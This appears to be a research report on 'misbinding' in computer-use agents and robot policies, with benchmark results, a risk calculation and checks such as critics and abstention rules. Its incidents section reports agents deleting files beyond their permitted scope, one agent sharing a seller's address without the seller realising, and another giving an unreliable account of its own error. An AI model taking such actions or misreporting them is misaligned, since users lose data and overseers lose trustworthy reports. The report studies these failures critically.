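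Jahin and Parvez also put numbered marks on the two candidates and asked the models for a number instead of a position. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 30% to 87%, which is good evidence that it could choose correctly once it knew the options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 22% to 57% and OS-Atlas-7B from 10% to 52%, but guessing between two marks would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 40%. Marks can also create a new binding problem, because the model has to attach each number to the right element. On questions about the order of items in a list, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy was 81% without marks and fell by 32 points with them.

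### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would give each model the same task on three versions of the same table. The original version would have identical Dispute buttons in every row. The second would keep the buttons in place but give each one a unique label, such as "Dispute B", and the instruction would name the correct button's label. The third would outline the correct button, so the model would only have to give its coordinates. Before each click, the model would also name the row and button it intended to use.

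The error rate in the outlined version would measure how often poor aim alone sends a click to another row. The error rate with unique labels would also include mistakes in finding and reading a label. If clicks on the wrong row were much more common with identical buttons than in either other version, the likely cause would be a failure to connect the button to its row. To check whether the agent had instead misread the instruction, experimenters could also ask for "the Dispute button in B's row", which removes the relation "below" but keeps the identical buttons.

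Changing the number of rows and the distance between them would then test two explanations from earlier research. If similar objects interfere with each other, errors should increase with the number of identical buttons even when the spacing stays the same. If crowding is the main cause, wider spacing should reduce errors. Icons would need a separate version of the test, in which the model first names each icon on its own. The test should include the strongest current models and real software as well as artificial tables, because results from *PointerBench* suggest a clean grid may be too easy to reveal the errors that remain.

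## Robots that act on the wrong object

Task success is weak evidence of correct binding when a scene has only one object that the robot could sensibly grasp. If there is a single bottle on the table, a robot that ignores the words "with the blue cap" still brings the right one. With several bottles, it can succeed without looking at the caps if the blue-capped bottle is always in the same place. A test of binding therefore needs scenes where several actions are possible and only the instruction determines which is correct.

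### Scenes in which only the instruction decides

*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated test of this kind, built from 1,757 household objects. The test has four families of tasks, and the example instructions below follow its templates.

| Task family | What the robot can choose from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Category | The target and five objects of other kinds | "Grasp the lemon" |
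| Attribute | The target and two objects of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material | "Lift the red mug" |
| Spatial relation | Two objects of the same kind, plus a reference object | "Pick the mug left of the plate" |
| Pick and place | Several objects and several destinations | "Pick up the apple and place it in the bowl" |

The test scores reaching and lifting separately. A run counts as a reach if the gripper comes within a set distance of the correct target, and as a lift if the robot then grasps and raises it. A robot that goes to the wrong object is not credited with a reach, while one that finds the right object but drops it misses only the lift. The reach score is an imperfect measure of which object the robot chose, because the gripper can pass close to the target on its way to something else.

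Zhao and colleagues trained four policies (models that turn observations into movements): π0, its successor π0.5, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, and Motus. Each training task had 100 demonstrations, and each result comes from 100 new runs. The table gives the percentage of runs with a reach, then the percentage with a lift. For pick and place, a third figure gives the percentage in which the object ended up in the right place.

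| Policy | Category | Attribute | Spatial relation | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34 / 4 | 44 / 5 | 36 / 2 | 64 / 7 / 3 |
| π0.5 | 82 / 57 | 81 / 62 | 46 / 15 | 88 / 48 / 36 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76 / 17 | 76 / 7 | 50 / 1 | 60 / 6 / 5 |
| Motus | 41 / 10 | 69 / 17 | 51 / 2 | 57 / 2 / 1 |

On attributes, GR00T N1.7 reached the right object more often than Motus, but it looks worse if judged by lifts alone, mainly because it had trouble grasping. π0.5 was the best at choosing objects by kind or attribute, and it did almost as well (81%) with kinds of object it had not handled in training.

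A robot that always reached for a random candidate would find the target 17% of the time in the category task and 33% in the attribute task. For spatial relations, a random choice between the two matching objects would be right 50% of the time, and none of the four policies did clearly better. In some of their failures, the arm may have reached neither object. But the same type of arm, controlled by π0.5, reached the right object in 88% of the pick-and-place runs, so the arm was probably not the main obstacle. The small model UI-Venus-2-9B had a similar weakness on spreadsheets, finding cells by name but almost never by their position relative to another cell.

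### What the wrongly chosen objects had in common

π0.5 failed to reach the target in 18 of the 100 category runs, and in most of these it lifted another object without difficulty. In 15 of the 18, the object it lifted shared a salient feature with the target, such as its colour, its shape or the way it can be gripped. Asked for the "yellow lemon", the robot went for a yellow bottle of lotion. Asked for the "stubby sharpener", it went for a cube-shaped object.

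Zhao and colleagues conclude that the policy responds to one part of a description without binding the whole description to one object. But the lotion bottle is yellow, so the robot may have bound every feature correctly and given colour more weight than the kind of object. The error would be misbinding only if the robot had treated the bottle as the lemon.

The figure of 15 out of 18 also needs a comparison with chance. Each scene had five distractors, and the list of features that could count as shared is broad. If four in five distractors had something salient in common with the target, a robot choosing among them at random would pick one that did in about 14 of 18 cases. Counting how many of the distractors the robot left alone also shared a feature would show whether it favored distractors that resembled the target.

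The problem also occurs on real robots. After training on 200 real demonstrations, π0.5 running on a two-armed robot reached the right object in 19 of 50 trials, each with at least five similar distractors. Adding 2,000 simulated demonstrations with more varied objects raised this to 34, but the robot still failed to reach the right object in almost a third of trials.

*FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs alongside a robot policy, selects the target and takes over when the policy seems to be failing. In one case involving a spatial relation, the robot was told to take the bowl next to the cookie box and put it on the plate. A detector found the candidate bowls, but a vision-language model chose the one next to the ramekin (a small baking dish), and the arm grasped that bowl.

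This error is easy to trace to the vision-language model because the model chose the bowl in a separate step from the robot policy. It is less clear why the model chose wrongly. It may have attached "next to the cookie box" to the wrong bowl, which would be a misbinding, or it may have mistaken the ramekin for the cookie box. Li and colleagues chose this single example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

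In another of their examples, the instruction asked for the bowl that was *not* between the plate and the ramekin, but the policy itself chose the one between them. The robot may have misread the relation, or it may just have done what it had practised, since taking the bowl between the plate and the ramekin is one of the standard tasks on which developers train such policies.

### Going to where the object used to be

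The practised tasks come from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks with demonstrations. In much of LIBERO, each instruction is paired with one arrangement of objects and one kind of movement, so a policy can do well by learning which movement goes with which instruction, without finding the named object in the image.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this rival explanation in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, using six policies trained on LIBERO. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction. In the other, they kept the scene but requested a different object in it, one that was not where it had been in its own demonstrations. They recorded where the gripper first closed. The table gives percentages of 100 or 200 runs for each policy and test.

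| Policy | Objects swapped: closed at the old place | Objects swapped: closed on the requested object | New request: closed where the scene's usual target stands | New request: closed where the requested object stood in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 100 | 0 | 83.5 | 15 |
| π0-FAST | 99.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 95.5 |
| π0 | 98.5 | 0 | 0 | 98.5 |
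| π0.5 | 60.5 | 21 | 18 | 78.5 |

After the swap, the first five policies went to the old location in 796 of 800 runs, and the gripper never closed on the requested object. The second test shows that the causes differed between policies. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly performed the task associated with the scene, regardless of the instruction. The three π models responded to the instruction but used it to recall a location. Across all six policies, the gripper closed on the newly requested object in only 2 of 1,000 runs.

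Most of these runs give no evidence that the policy attached the wrong name or feature to anything in the image, although nearly all of them would count as choosing the wrong object if we looked only at which object the robot picked up.

### A policy that finds the object but goes elsewhere

π0.5 had often located the object it failed to reach. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the words for an object attended to each part of the image. After they moved the object, attention from its name to its new position was about 6.4 times the image average. In π0 it was below average, so π0 may really have lost track of the object.

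The researchers then tested whether π0.5 was using this information. The instruction can reach the part of the model that generates movements directly, or it can change the visual tokens which that part reads. They blocked one route at a time in 200 runs with swapped objects. The counts below exclude reaches that might have been lucky because the object had moved to a place the policy had learned from another task.

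| Condition | Reached the moved object | Went to the old place |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 | 119 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 | 112 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 | 61 |

The route through the image therefore guides the arm to the object, while the direct route pulls it towards the remembered place. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs in the original scenes. When the object is in its usual place, both routes lead the arm to the same spot, so ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict.

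Zhang and colleagues used this finding to correct the movements without retraining. π0.5 generates a movement by starting from random noise and adjusting it in small steps. At each step, they compared the model's usual adjustment v with the adjustments it would make with each route blocked:

- effect of the image route: g = v − v(image route blocked)
- effect of the direct route: d = v − v(direct route blocked)
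- corrected adjustment = v + 5g − d

In an invented one-dimensional example, positive numbers point towards the moved object and negative numbers towards its old place. If v is −1.0 and blocking the image route changes it to −1.5, then g is 0.5. If blocking the direct route changes v to 0.3, then d is −1.3. The corrected adjustment is −1.0 + 2.5 + 1.3 = 2.8, so the arm now moves towards the object.

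On LIBERO's ten object-picking tasks with swapped positions, this correction raised π0.5's rate of reaching the target from 22.0% to 52.6% and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. On the original tasks, success fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction did not help with a bottle of barbecue sauce, whose name did not direct the model's attention to the right part of the image. Even within one policy, some wrong reaches come from a memorized position and others from a failure to find the object.

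### Familiar movements that still follow what the camera sees

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested π0.5 in 381 runs after changing the instruction or the scene. The robot did the original task in 52% of runs and another task from its training in 15%. Including a few mixtures of familiar movements, it fell back on familiar movements in 69%, though it did not blindly replay stored coordinates. It followed the changed requirement, at least approximately, in 27%, and moved with no recognisable plan in 4%. A second person independently labelled 117 of the runs and agreed on 91% of them about whether the robot had fallen back on a familiar movement.

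Three of their tests used an unchanged instruction and different arrangements of objects:

- When they moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 runs.
- When they swapped the target with another object, it picked the right one in only 3 of 30.
- When they swapped the two and also moved the object now in the target's old place by 10 cm, it picked up that wrong object in all nine runs, adjusting its reach to the new position.

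The policy thus uses vision to steer its hand over the last few centimetres, but by then it has already chosen the wrong object. To an observer, the robot appears to have confidently misidentified the object.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the demonstrations. If the same instruction always goes with nearly the same movement, a policy that relies on the instruction alone fits the data as well as one that looks for the object. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change this. The researchers therefore added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement, mostly by mirroring the scenes. In a matched comparison, these demonstrations and a change to how training paired the examples raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%.

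The clearest evidence comes from a real robot arm that researchers trained on 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four. With objects in positions it had never seen, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials after training on one layout and in 30 of 40 after training on four. Training on matched pairs of layouts raised this to 35 of 40. Varying the objects' positions in training should have helped much less if most of the failures had come from an inability to tell the objects apart.

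The new training also helped only with the parts of the instruction that the demonstrations varied. Before it, when an instruction named a new destination, π0.5 still put the object in the old place in 29 of 30 runs. Afterward, it did so in only 3. But when an instruction named a different object to pick up, it kept picking up the usual black bowl. Every training instruction in that group of tasks had named that bowl, so the policy could learn them without using the object's name.

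*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, by Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), measured how changing LIBERO instructions affected the movements that the policies π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 predicted. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene had comparatively little effect, while reversing a direction word such as "left" had a strong effect. These measurements show that direction words influence the movement, but not that the policies interpret them correctly.

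### Why the results for π0.5 differ so much

Zhao and colleagues also changed only the instruction, and their version of π0.5 usually followed it. The model reached the original target in 74 of 100 scenes and, when the instruction named a different object, reached that one in 72. When the instruction named an object that wasn't there, the model still reached for something in 99. After the same kind of change, π0.5 trained on LIBERO reached the requested object in 2 of 200 runs.

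The most likely reason is the training data. *InstructMove* varies the arrangement of objects, so no location is reliably paired with any instruction. The errors with the lotion bottle and the cube-shaped object are therefore better explained by partial matching or misbinding than by a remembered location. For most wrong reaches in LIBERO, a remembered location is the better explanation.

Some published scores that seem to show policies ignoring instructions are unreliable. Chen and colleagues found a fault in the released code of LIBERO-PRO, a widely used modified version of LIBERO. In tests that changed the instruction, the code gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the new one. After correcting the fault, they measured 53% success for π0.5 on one set of changed tasks. Li and colleagues list 1% for the same model and type of test, and the fault may explain much of that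 gap. The fault does not affect the tests with swapped objects, which keep the original instruction.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

The two-bottle example can show how to tell misbinding from a remembered movement. Suppose a robot learned "bring the bottle with the blue cap" at one table, where that bottle always stood on the left, and "bring the bottle with the white cap" at another, where that bottle always stood on the right. All the tests below take place at the first table. The entries show where the robot would reach.

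| Test | Correct binding | Occasional misbinding | Place recalled from the instruction | Place recalled from the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual layout, blue requested | Left | Left, sometimes right | Left | Left |
| Bottles swapped, blue requested | Right | Right, sometimes left | Left | Left |
| Only the caps swapped, blue requested | Right | Right, sometimes left | Left | Left |
| Usual layout, white requested | Right | Right, sometimes left | Right | Left |
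| Bottles swapped, white requested | Left | Left, sometimes right | Right | Left |

Only the pattern across all five rows separates the four explanations. In the usual layout with the usual request, only misbinding produces errors, and a robot that remembers places makes none. After the bottles are swapped, a reach to the left fits three of the four explanations.

Swapping only the caps matches the definition of binding most closely, because the colours and bottles stay the same and only their pairing changes. A robot that identifies the water bottle by its contents, without looking at the cap, would pass the test with swapped bottles but fail this one. *InstructMove*'s attribute tasks are similar in that the candidates are of the same kind, but they don't compare a scene with a copy in which two objects have exchanged attributes.

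To help confirm a misbinding, the experimenter could also replace the other bottle with a mug, with the blue-capped bottle on the right. Errors caused by confusing the two caps should then mostly disappear, while a robot that relies on a remembered location would reach for the mug. Each test needs many runs because real policies mix these behaviours, as π0.5 did.

### What high success rates show about binding

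Robots driven by newer models have had some impressive successes. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reported a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

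The 96% success rate is good evidence that perception, grasping and placing can work together reliably in a real factory. If taking the wrong part counted as a failure, such errors occurred in at most 4% of attempts under those conditions. But a robot that always finds the same part in the same bin can succeed by remembering the bin, so how strong the evidence is for correct binding depends on how many similar parts were within reach, whether they changed places, and whether the instruction determined which one to take.

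π0.5 shows how much difference this can make. Its success rate on the original LIBERO tasks was 96.7%, almost the same as the factory figure, and it fell to 16.6% on the object-picking tasks once the objects had changed places. DeepMind's models are different and may well cope better. But a high score in a familiar arrangement can't rule out a drop of this kind, and exchanging the contents of two bins for a few trials would be a cheap way to look for one.

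The 61 successes and 39 failures in simulation are similarly hard to interpret. A humanoid can fail because it loses its balance, misses a grasp or runs out of time, even when it has chosen the right object. To measure binding, the test would have to record which object the robot approached first and which others it could have taken instead.

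## When a misread scene leads to harm

The argument that misbinding makes autonomous agents unsafe has five premises:

1. Deployed agents still misbind at some rate.
2. A misbinding tends to select another real object, so the action works.
3. The action looks normal, because the agent has permission for it and gives a sensible reason.
4. Some of these actions cannot be undone.
5. Agents take many steps with little supervision.

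If all five premises are true, agents will sometimes do lasting damage to the wrong thing before anyone notices. The premises don't establish how often this will happen.

### Misbinding in deployed agents

The two commercial models that Xu and colleagues tested on *InstaBind-Lite* still made binding errors on roughly 6% and 9% of questions. An agent may make far fewer of these errors in its work, as Claude Fable 5 did on clean spreadsheets.

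Agents may also depend less on screens in the future. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects agents to stop navigating websites the way people do. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. An agent that receives a list of orders as structured data doesn't have to work out from pixels which price belongs to which product.

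That change will take time, and Li herself expects businesses to adopt the standard unevenly. Meta's personal agent, Muse, still uses the screen in some cases. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) describes tests in which Muse read private messages on an Apple laptop through the computer's accessibility and screenshot tools. An agent that receives structured data must still choose the right record.

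The first premise holds despite these objections because it requires only an error rate above zero. It doesn't specify how high the rate is, so we know little about how serious the danger is until someone measures the rate in a deployed agent.

### Wrong targets that work

A misbinding involves something that really is in the scene, so the agent usually has something to act on. Most wrong clicks by small models hit another element, and π0.5 usually lifted the wrong object without difficulty. But many on-screen elements are plain text, and many working controls only open a menu, so an agent could often click the wrong element but rarely do anything that matters.

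This objection is weaker for copies of the same control. The Dispute button in A's row does the same thing as the one in B's row, so confusing the two changes which invoice the agent disputes but not the kind of action. The danger of confusing two copies therefore depends mostly on how dangerous the requested action was. Choosing the wrong row would waste a few seconds if the user had asked the agent to open an invoice, but it would delete the wrong file if the user had asked it to delete one from a list.

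Confusing different controls can be worse, because it can turn a harmless request, such as reviewing an invoice, into a harmful action, such as paying it.

### Actions that look normal

An agent that disputes invoice A has permission to dispute invoices, so a rule against forbidden actions would not stop it. Its stated reason might be "I am disputing the invoice below the paid one", which is what the user requested, so a reviewer who read only that reason would find nothing wrong.

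The action looks normal to someone who lacks the context, but a reviewer who also looks at the page could see the mistake. To do so, the reviewer has to work out which row the instruction refers to and which row the click is in. The agent went wrong at these steps, and an automated reviewer could too.

An agent can surprise its user without clearly breaking a rule. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse negotiated a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising that someone was coming. When Sood wrote, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation the seller had already given. Nothing in the account points to misbinding.

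### Actions that cannot be undone

Zhang and colleagues give three examples of wrong clicks that may be impossible to reverse: submitting a payment, permanently deleting a file, and sending confidential information to the wrong person.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe a failure they call irreversibility blindness, in which an agent requires no more confidence to click "Confirm Delete" than to click "Next". Their paper argues for a general theory of agents and doesn't measure how often this failure happens.

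Much software helps people catch or undo mistakes, with confirmation windows, recycle bins and refunds. Wang and colleagues also consider terminal commands far more consequential and harder to reverse than clicks, because some delete data immediately without asking for confirmation. An agent working through a terminal reads text, so visual misbinding can't cause its mistakes. The most destructive actions may therefore be concentrated in terminals, where this error doesn't occur.

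Confirmation windows help less than they seem to when the agent has confused one object with another. A window with the text "Dispute this invoice?" matches the agent's plan even if the agent opened it from the wrong invoice. Showing the invoice number and amount helps more, provided the agent compares them with the instruction.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on the environment, including what backups exist. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes in November 2026 while renumbering pages. The professor, William Baude, recovered the files only because Dropbox kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach.

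A robot's actions often become irreversible only after the grasp. A robot that picks up the cleaning fluid can put it down again, but it can't undo pouring it into someone's glass.

### Many steps and few checks

*OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) describes Dots as able to work without supervision or assistance. Agents' tasks can be long, and one agent using desktop software for materials science averaged 39 steps per task.

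Companies can have agents ask for a person's approval before important steps. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot detects that the price of a recently bought television has fallen by $300, checks the shop's policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. If agents always stopped for approval before payments, deletions and messages, the number of unsupervised steps between those stops would matter much less.

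But approval prevents a misbinding only if the person can see which object the agent has selected. A request such as "Shall I dispute the invoice below the paid one?" repeats the instruction, so the user will probably agree even if the agent is about to click in A's row. Premise 5 is therefore too broad. The risk comes from consequential steps where nobody checks that the selected object is the intended one.

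### A calculation with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows how small error rates add up. Its three inputs are assumptions, chosen for illustration:

- p = 1%, the chance that any one click hits the wrong element
- n = 50, the number of clicks in a task
- q = 2%, the share of wrong elements that are destructive, meaning that clicking them does damage the user can't easily undo

If every click carries the same risk, independently of the others, the results are:

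- chance of at least one wrong click = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%
- chance of damage = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9998⁵⁰ ≈ 1%

About one task in 100 therefore ends in damage. When the chance of damage is small, it is close to n × p × q, so halving any one of these assumed values roughly halves it. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | At least one wrong click | Damage |
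|---|---|---|
| p = 1%, n = 50, q = 2% | 39% | 1.0% |
| p = 0.1% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| p = 5% | 92% | 4.9% |
| n = 10 | 9.6% | 0.2% |
| n = 200 | 87% | 3.9% |
| q = 0.2% | 39% | 0.1% |
| q = 10% | 39% | 4.9% |

Errors in the assumptions also multiply. If all three estimates are double their true values, the true figure is about one task in 800, and if all three are half their true values, it is about one in 13.

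Evidence for the three numbers is uneven. The assumed length of 50 clicks is plausible for desktop work but probably too long for a simple purchase. An error rate of 1% per click is close to the estimate for the materials science agent but far below the rates of small models on crowded professional software. The value of q is a guess, because the studies of wrong clicks recorded where the clicks landed but not what they would have done.

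The calculation also includes wrong clicks from every cause, such as poor aim and misread icons. If misbinding caused a third of these clicks, it would cause damage in about one task in 300.

### When errors cluster

The independence assumption is probably wrong, because errors concentrate on screens full of look-alike controls. In each row of the next table, p still averages 1% over all clicks, and destructive controls make up on average 2% of the wrong elements available. The rows differ only in how these risks are spread.

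| How the risk is spread | At least one wrong click | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all clicks | 39% | 1.0% |
| 10% error rate on five clicks in every task, none on the rest | 41% | 1.0% |
| 10% error rate on every click in one task out of ten, none in the other tasks | 10% | 1.0% |
| The same, with all destructive controls in the error-prone tasks, where they make up 20% of the wrong elements | 10% | 6.4% |

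Moving the errors around within a task hardly matters. Concentrating them in a few tasks means far fewer tasks contain an error, but each affected task contains about five. The chance of damage changes a lot only in the last row, where the agent makes most of its mistakes in places where mistakes are destructive, such as a file manager with a Delete button beside every file. Multiplying the two averages would then underestimate the damage about sixfold. It would overestimate the damage if designers kept destructive controls well apart from anything that resembles them.

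An agent that misreads a table once may misread it the same way when it tries again. Different models also often choose the same distractor, so a redesigned page could mislead many users' agents on the same day. The average damage per task might stay the same, but the damage would come in bursts. People can also provoke these errors on purpose, in which case an average measured on ordinary screens would be a poor guide to the risk.

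### How many people use such agents

*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts and services the user lets them access. In December 2026, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse within a month and a half. Osmonbekov reports that a quarter of them use it daily, that shopping is the most common use, and that the average purchase is over $200.

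These figures let us check the invented numbers. A quarter of 10 million is 2.5 million people. If each gave Muse one 50-click task a day and one task in 100 ended in damage, 25,000 tasks would end in damage every day. Serious damage on that scale would be hard to miss, so at least one of the invented numbers is probably too high for Muse. Muse may click less often, choose better, or mostly handle purchases that people can return.

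With this many users, even a very low rate of harm would matter. If one task in 100,000 caused damage, there would be 25 cases a day. Users would bear much of the loss because, as Paul notes, they are responsible for what the agent does under Meta's terms of service. Some banks and retailers have reduced the risk by blocking agents.

### Reported incidents

Several agents have acted on something the user did not intend. Nobody has traced any of the incidents below to misbinding.

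The case closest to a visual error involves groceries. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) reports that an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs after his agent put four cartons of 18 in his online cart. The agent suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in a photograph of his shopping list. When Smith replied that the list did not include eggs, the agent wrote that it had added them for no reason.

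If eggs weren't on the list, this was a hallucination or an error with no visual cause. The agent also said in its message that Smith had checked out the cart himself. If so, a person had the chance to catch the error and missed it.

The exchange also shows why an agent's own account of an error is poor evidence of its cause. The explanation about the photograph was plausible, and only the user's knowledge of the list ruled it out. The same caution applies to the deleted lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* quotes Claude as blaming "my own carelessness", a phrase that could describe almost any mistake.

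Another deletion looks more like a click in the wrong row. In September 2026, according to Cross, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to modify only a test copy. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* treats this as an allegation. As in a misbinding, the tool applied a permitted kind of action to the wrong one of two similar targets. But Cross says the tool misjudged where the test copy ended because of a Windows link between folders, so the confusion came from file paths rather than an image.

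In a third group of cases, Paul reports, Meta employees complained that Muse had sent them messages about product orders they had not placed and bank balances that were not theirs. If the balances were real, the system had misbound them, attaching one person's data to another person. If Muse had invented them, they were hallucinations, which is how Meta explained many of the messages. Reuters could not establish which explanation was right. The error would not be visual in either case, but the difference matters to users because only misbinding would expose someone's private data.

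Some reports of damage by agents turn out to be doubtful. In October 2026, stories spread that an AI agent had deleted the edited footage of a Swedish reality series. Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that the broadcaster, TV4, denied this. TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026) in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*.

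The lack of a confirmed case of serious harm from misbinding is only weak evidence that misbinding is harmless. To confirm one, an investigator would need the screenshot, the instruction, the position of the click and some record of which target the agent was trying to select. News stories rarely include all of these, and users who find that an agent disputed the wrong invoice may have no reason to ask for them. Still, a confirmed case would be the best evidence that misbinding causes serious harm in practice, and that evidence is missing.

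### Two comparisons from older systems

Xu and colleagues mention two earlier failures of automated vision, neither of which involved a vision-language model. In Ningbo, China, a traffic system reportedly mistook a face in a bus advertisement for a jaywalker. The face was in view, but the system gave it a role that the person pictured did not have. This resembles misbinding, although the system may just have failed to tell a picture from a person.

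In the second case, a car with a developmental self-driving system struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian before the collision. The system had evidently detected the pedestrian, so the failure was not simply one of overlooking an object. In this respect, the crash is similar to an agent seeing every button on a page and still acting on the wrong one.

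The reported changes were in how the system classified one object over time, not a mix-up between two objects, so they don't prove that misbinding has caused a death. They also don't show that a stable classification would have prevented the crash, because the car still had to predict the pedestrian's path and brake in time. A driving log would support the argument directly if it showed the system assigning one road user's position or direction to another and then steering or braking on that basis.

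## Which checks catch the error before the action

A check can stop a misbinding only if it compares the object the agent is about to act on with the object the user meant. Many checks compare something else, such as the agent's stated reason with the instruction. Suppose the agent on the invoice page has correctly chosen invoice B but assigned invoice A's buttons to it. Its reason matches the instruction and it has permission to dispute invoices, but it is about to click A's Dispute button at (1000, 300).

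### Reading the program's own list of controls

Programs on macOS and Windows can expose a list of their controls, which screen readers use. An entry may give a control's name, role, state, position, supported actions and place in the window's hierarchy. TACTILE, a tool Liu and colleagues released in July 2026, gives the agent this list first. It uses text recognised in the screenshot, and then the image itself, only where the list is insufficient. If a button supports a press action, TACTILE can press it without using coordinates.

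This prevents near misses, but it can prevent row errors only if the list records which row each button belongs to. Even then, it doesn't help if the agent has misread "below" and is targeting invoice A.

With TACTILE, OpenAI's agent Codex completed 55.3% of Mac tasks in programs with useful lists, up from 45.2%. Where the lists were missing or unreliable, the completion rate rose from 27.8% to 33.3%. These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many wrong clicks the lists prevented.

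The main weakness of element lists is incomplete coverage. Agents often need recognised text or the image to read chat histories in WeChat or the editing timeline in CapCut. Lists can also be out of date, contain controls without names, or be very long, with 468 elements in one Zoom task. TACTILE shortens the lists for the model, but this may remove the entry the agent needs.

For tasks that stay within web pages, Anthropic recommends a browser tool that reads and acts on the page itself.

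### A critic that looks at the click

A critic is a model that evaluates a proposed action before the program carries it out. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (Lee, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier critic that approved a wrong click because it relied on the agent's description of the action. The agent wrote that it would click the "Sales" menu, but its coordinates pointed to the adjacent "Catalog" icon.

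Their own critic, HiViG, checks the coordinates:

1. The program draws a red X on the screenshot where the click would land.
2. The critic names the element under the X and the elements around it.
3. It compares that element with the agent's description and predicts what the click will do.
4. It grades the action against the user's instruction. If the grade is bad, it explains why, and the agent revises the action.

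HiViG raised Gemini-3-Flash's average success on web, mobile and desktop tasks from 41.4% to 50.4%. Much of this gain came from HiViG's running summary of the agent's progress rather than from catching wrong targets. On the web tasks, checking clicks raised success from 30.5% to 35.1%, while the summary alone raised it from 30.5% to 42.9%.

A separate test on actions that people had labelled right or wrong gives a better idea of what the critic misses. Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 59.3%, an F1 score of 71.4% and a false rejection rate of 1.9%. These figures imply roughly the following results per 1,000 actions.

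| | Critic approved | Critic rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions (518) | 508 | 10 |
| Wrong actions (482) | 397 | 85 |

About nine in ten of the actions HiViG flagged were wrong, but it flagged only 18% of all wrong actions. The share of correct flags also depends on how common errors are. If only 100 of 10,000 clicks were wrong, and HiViG flagged wrong and right clicks at the same rates as before, it would flag about 18 wrong clicks and 188 right ones, so only about one flag in 12 would be correct.

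A critic's false alarms can do more harm than the errors it catches would have done. The earlier critic lowered Gemini-3-Flash's success on the web tasks from 30.5% to 22.1%. HiViG increased a Qwen agent's average step time from 8.2 to 17.4 seconds.

On the invoice page, the red X would mark a button with the right label, so HiViG would have to identify the button's row to reject the click. HiViG's training included actions that ignored a position or attribute in the instruction, but it still did not flag the error when an agent chose dark red instead of red in a drawing program.

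### Abstaining when the model is unsure

An agent can also measure its own uncertainty and decline to click. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGround*, use one model both to choose a click and to check it. The program draws a red circle at the proposed point, enlarges the area around it, and asks whether the circle is on the right element. The probabilities of the two possible answers give a score:

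v = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

A second score, e, is calculated in the same way from a question about whether anything on the whole screen fits the instruction. The agent abstains if (v + e) / 2 is below 0.03.

The researchers tested this rule on 564 instructions, 54 of which referred to something that wasn't on the screen. They also tried a rule that used only e, with a threshold of 0.01.

| Model | Rule | Correct refusals (of 54) | False refusals (of 510) |
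|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Both scores | 15 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Whole screen only | 24 | 31 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Both scores | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Whole screen only | 34 | 19 |

The combined rule rarely refuses a valid instruction, but it misses most absent targets. The researchers chose its threshold using these same instructions, so the rule may do worse on others.

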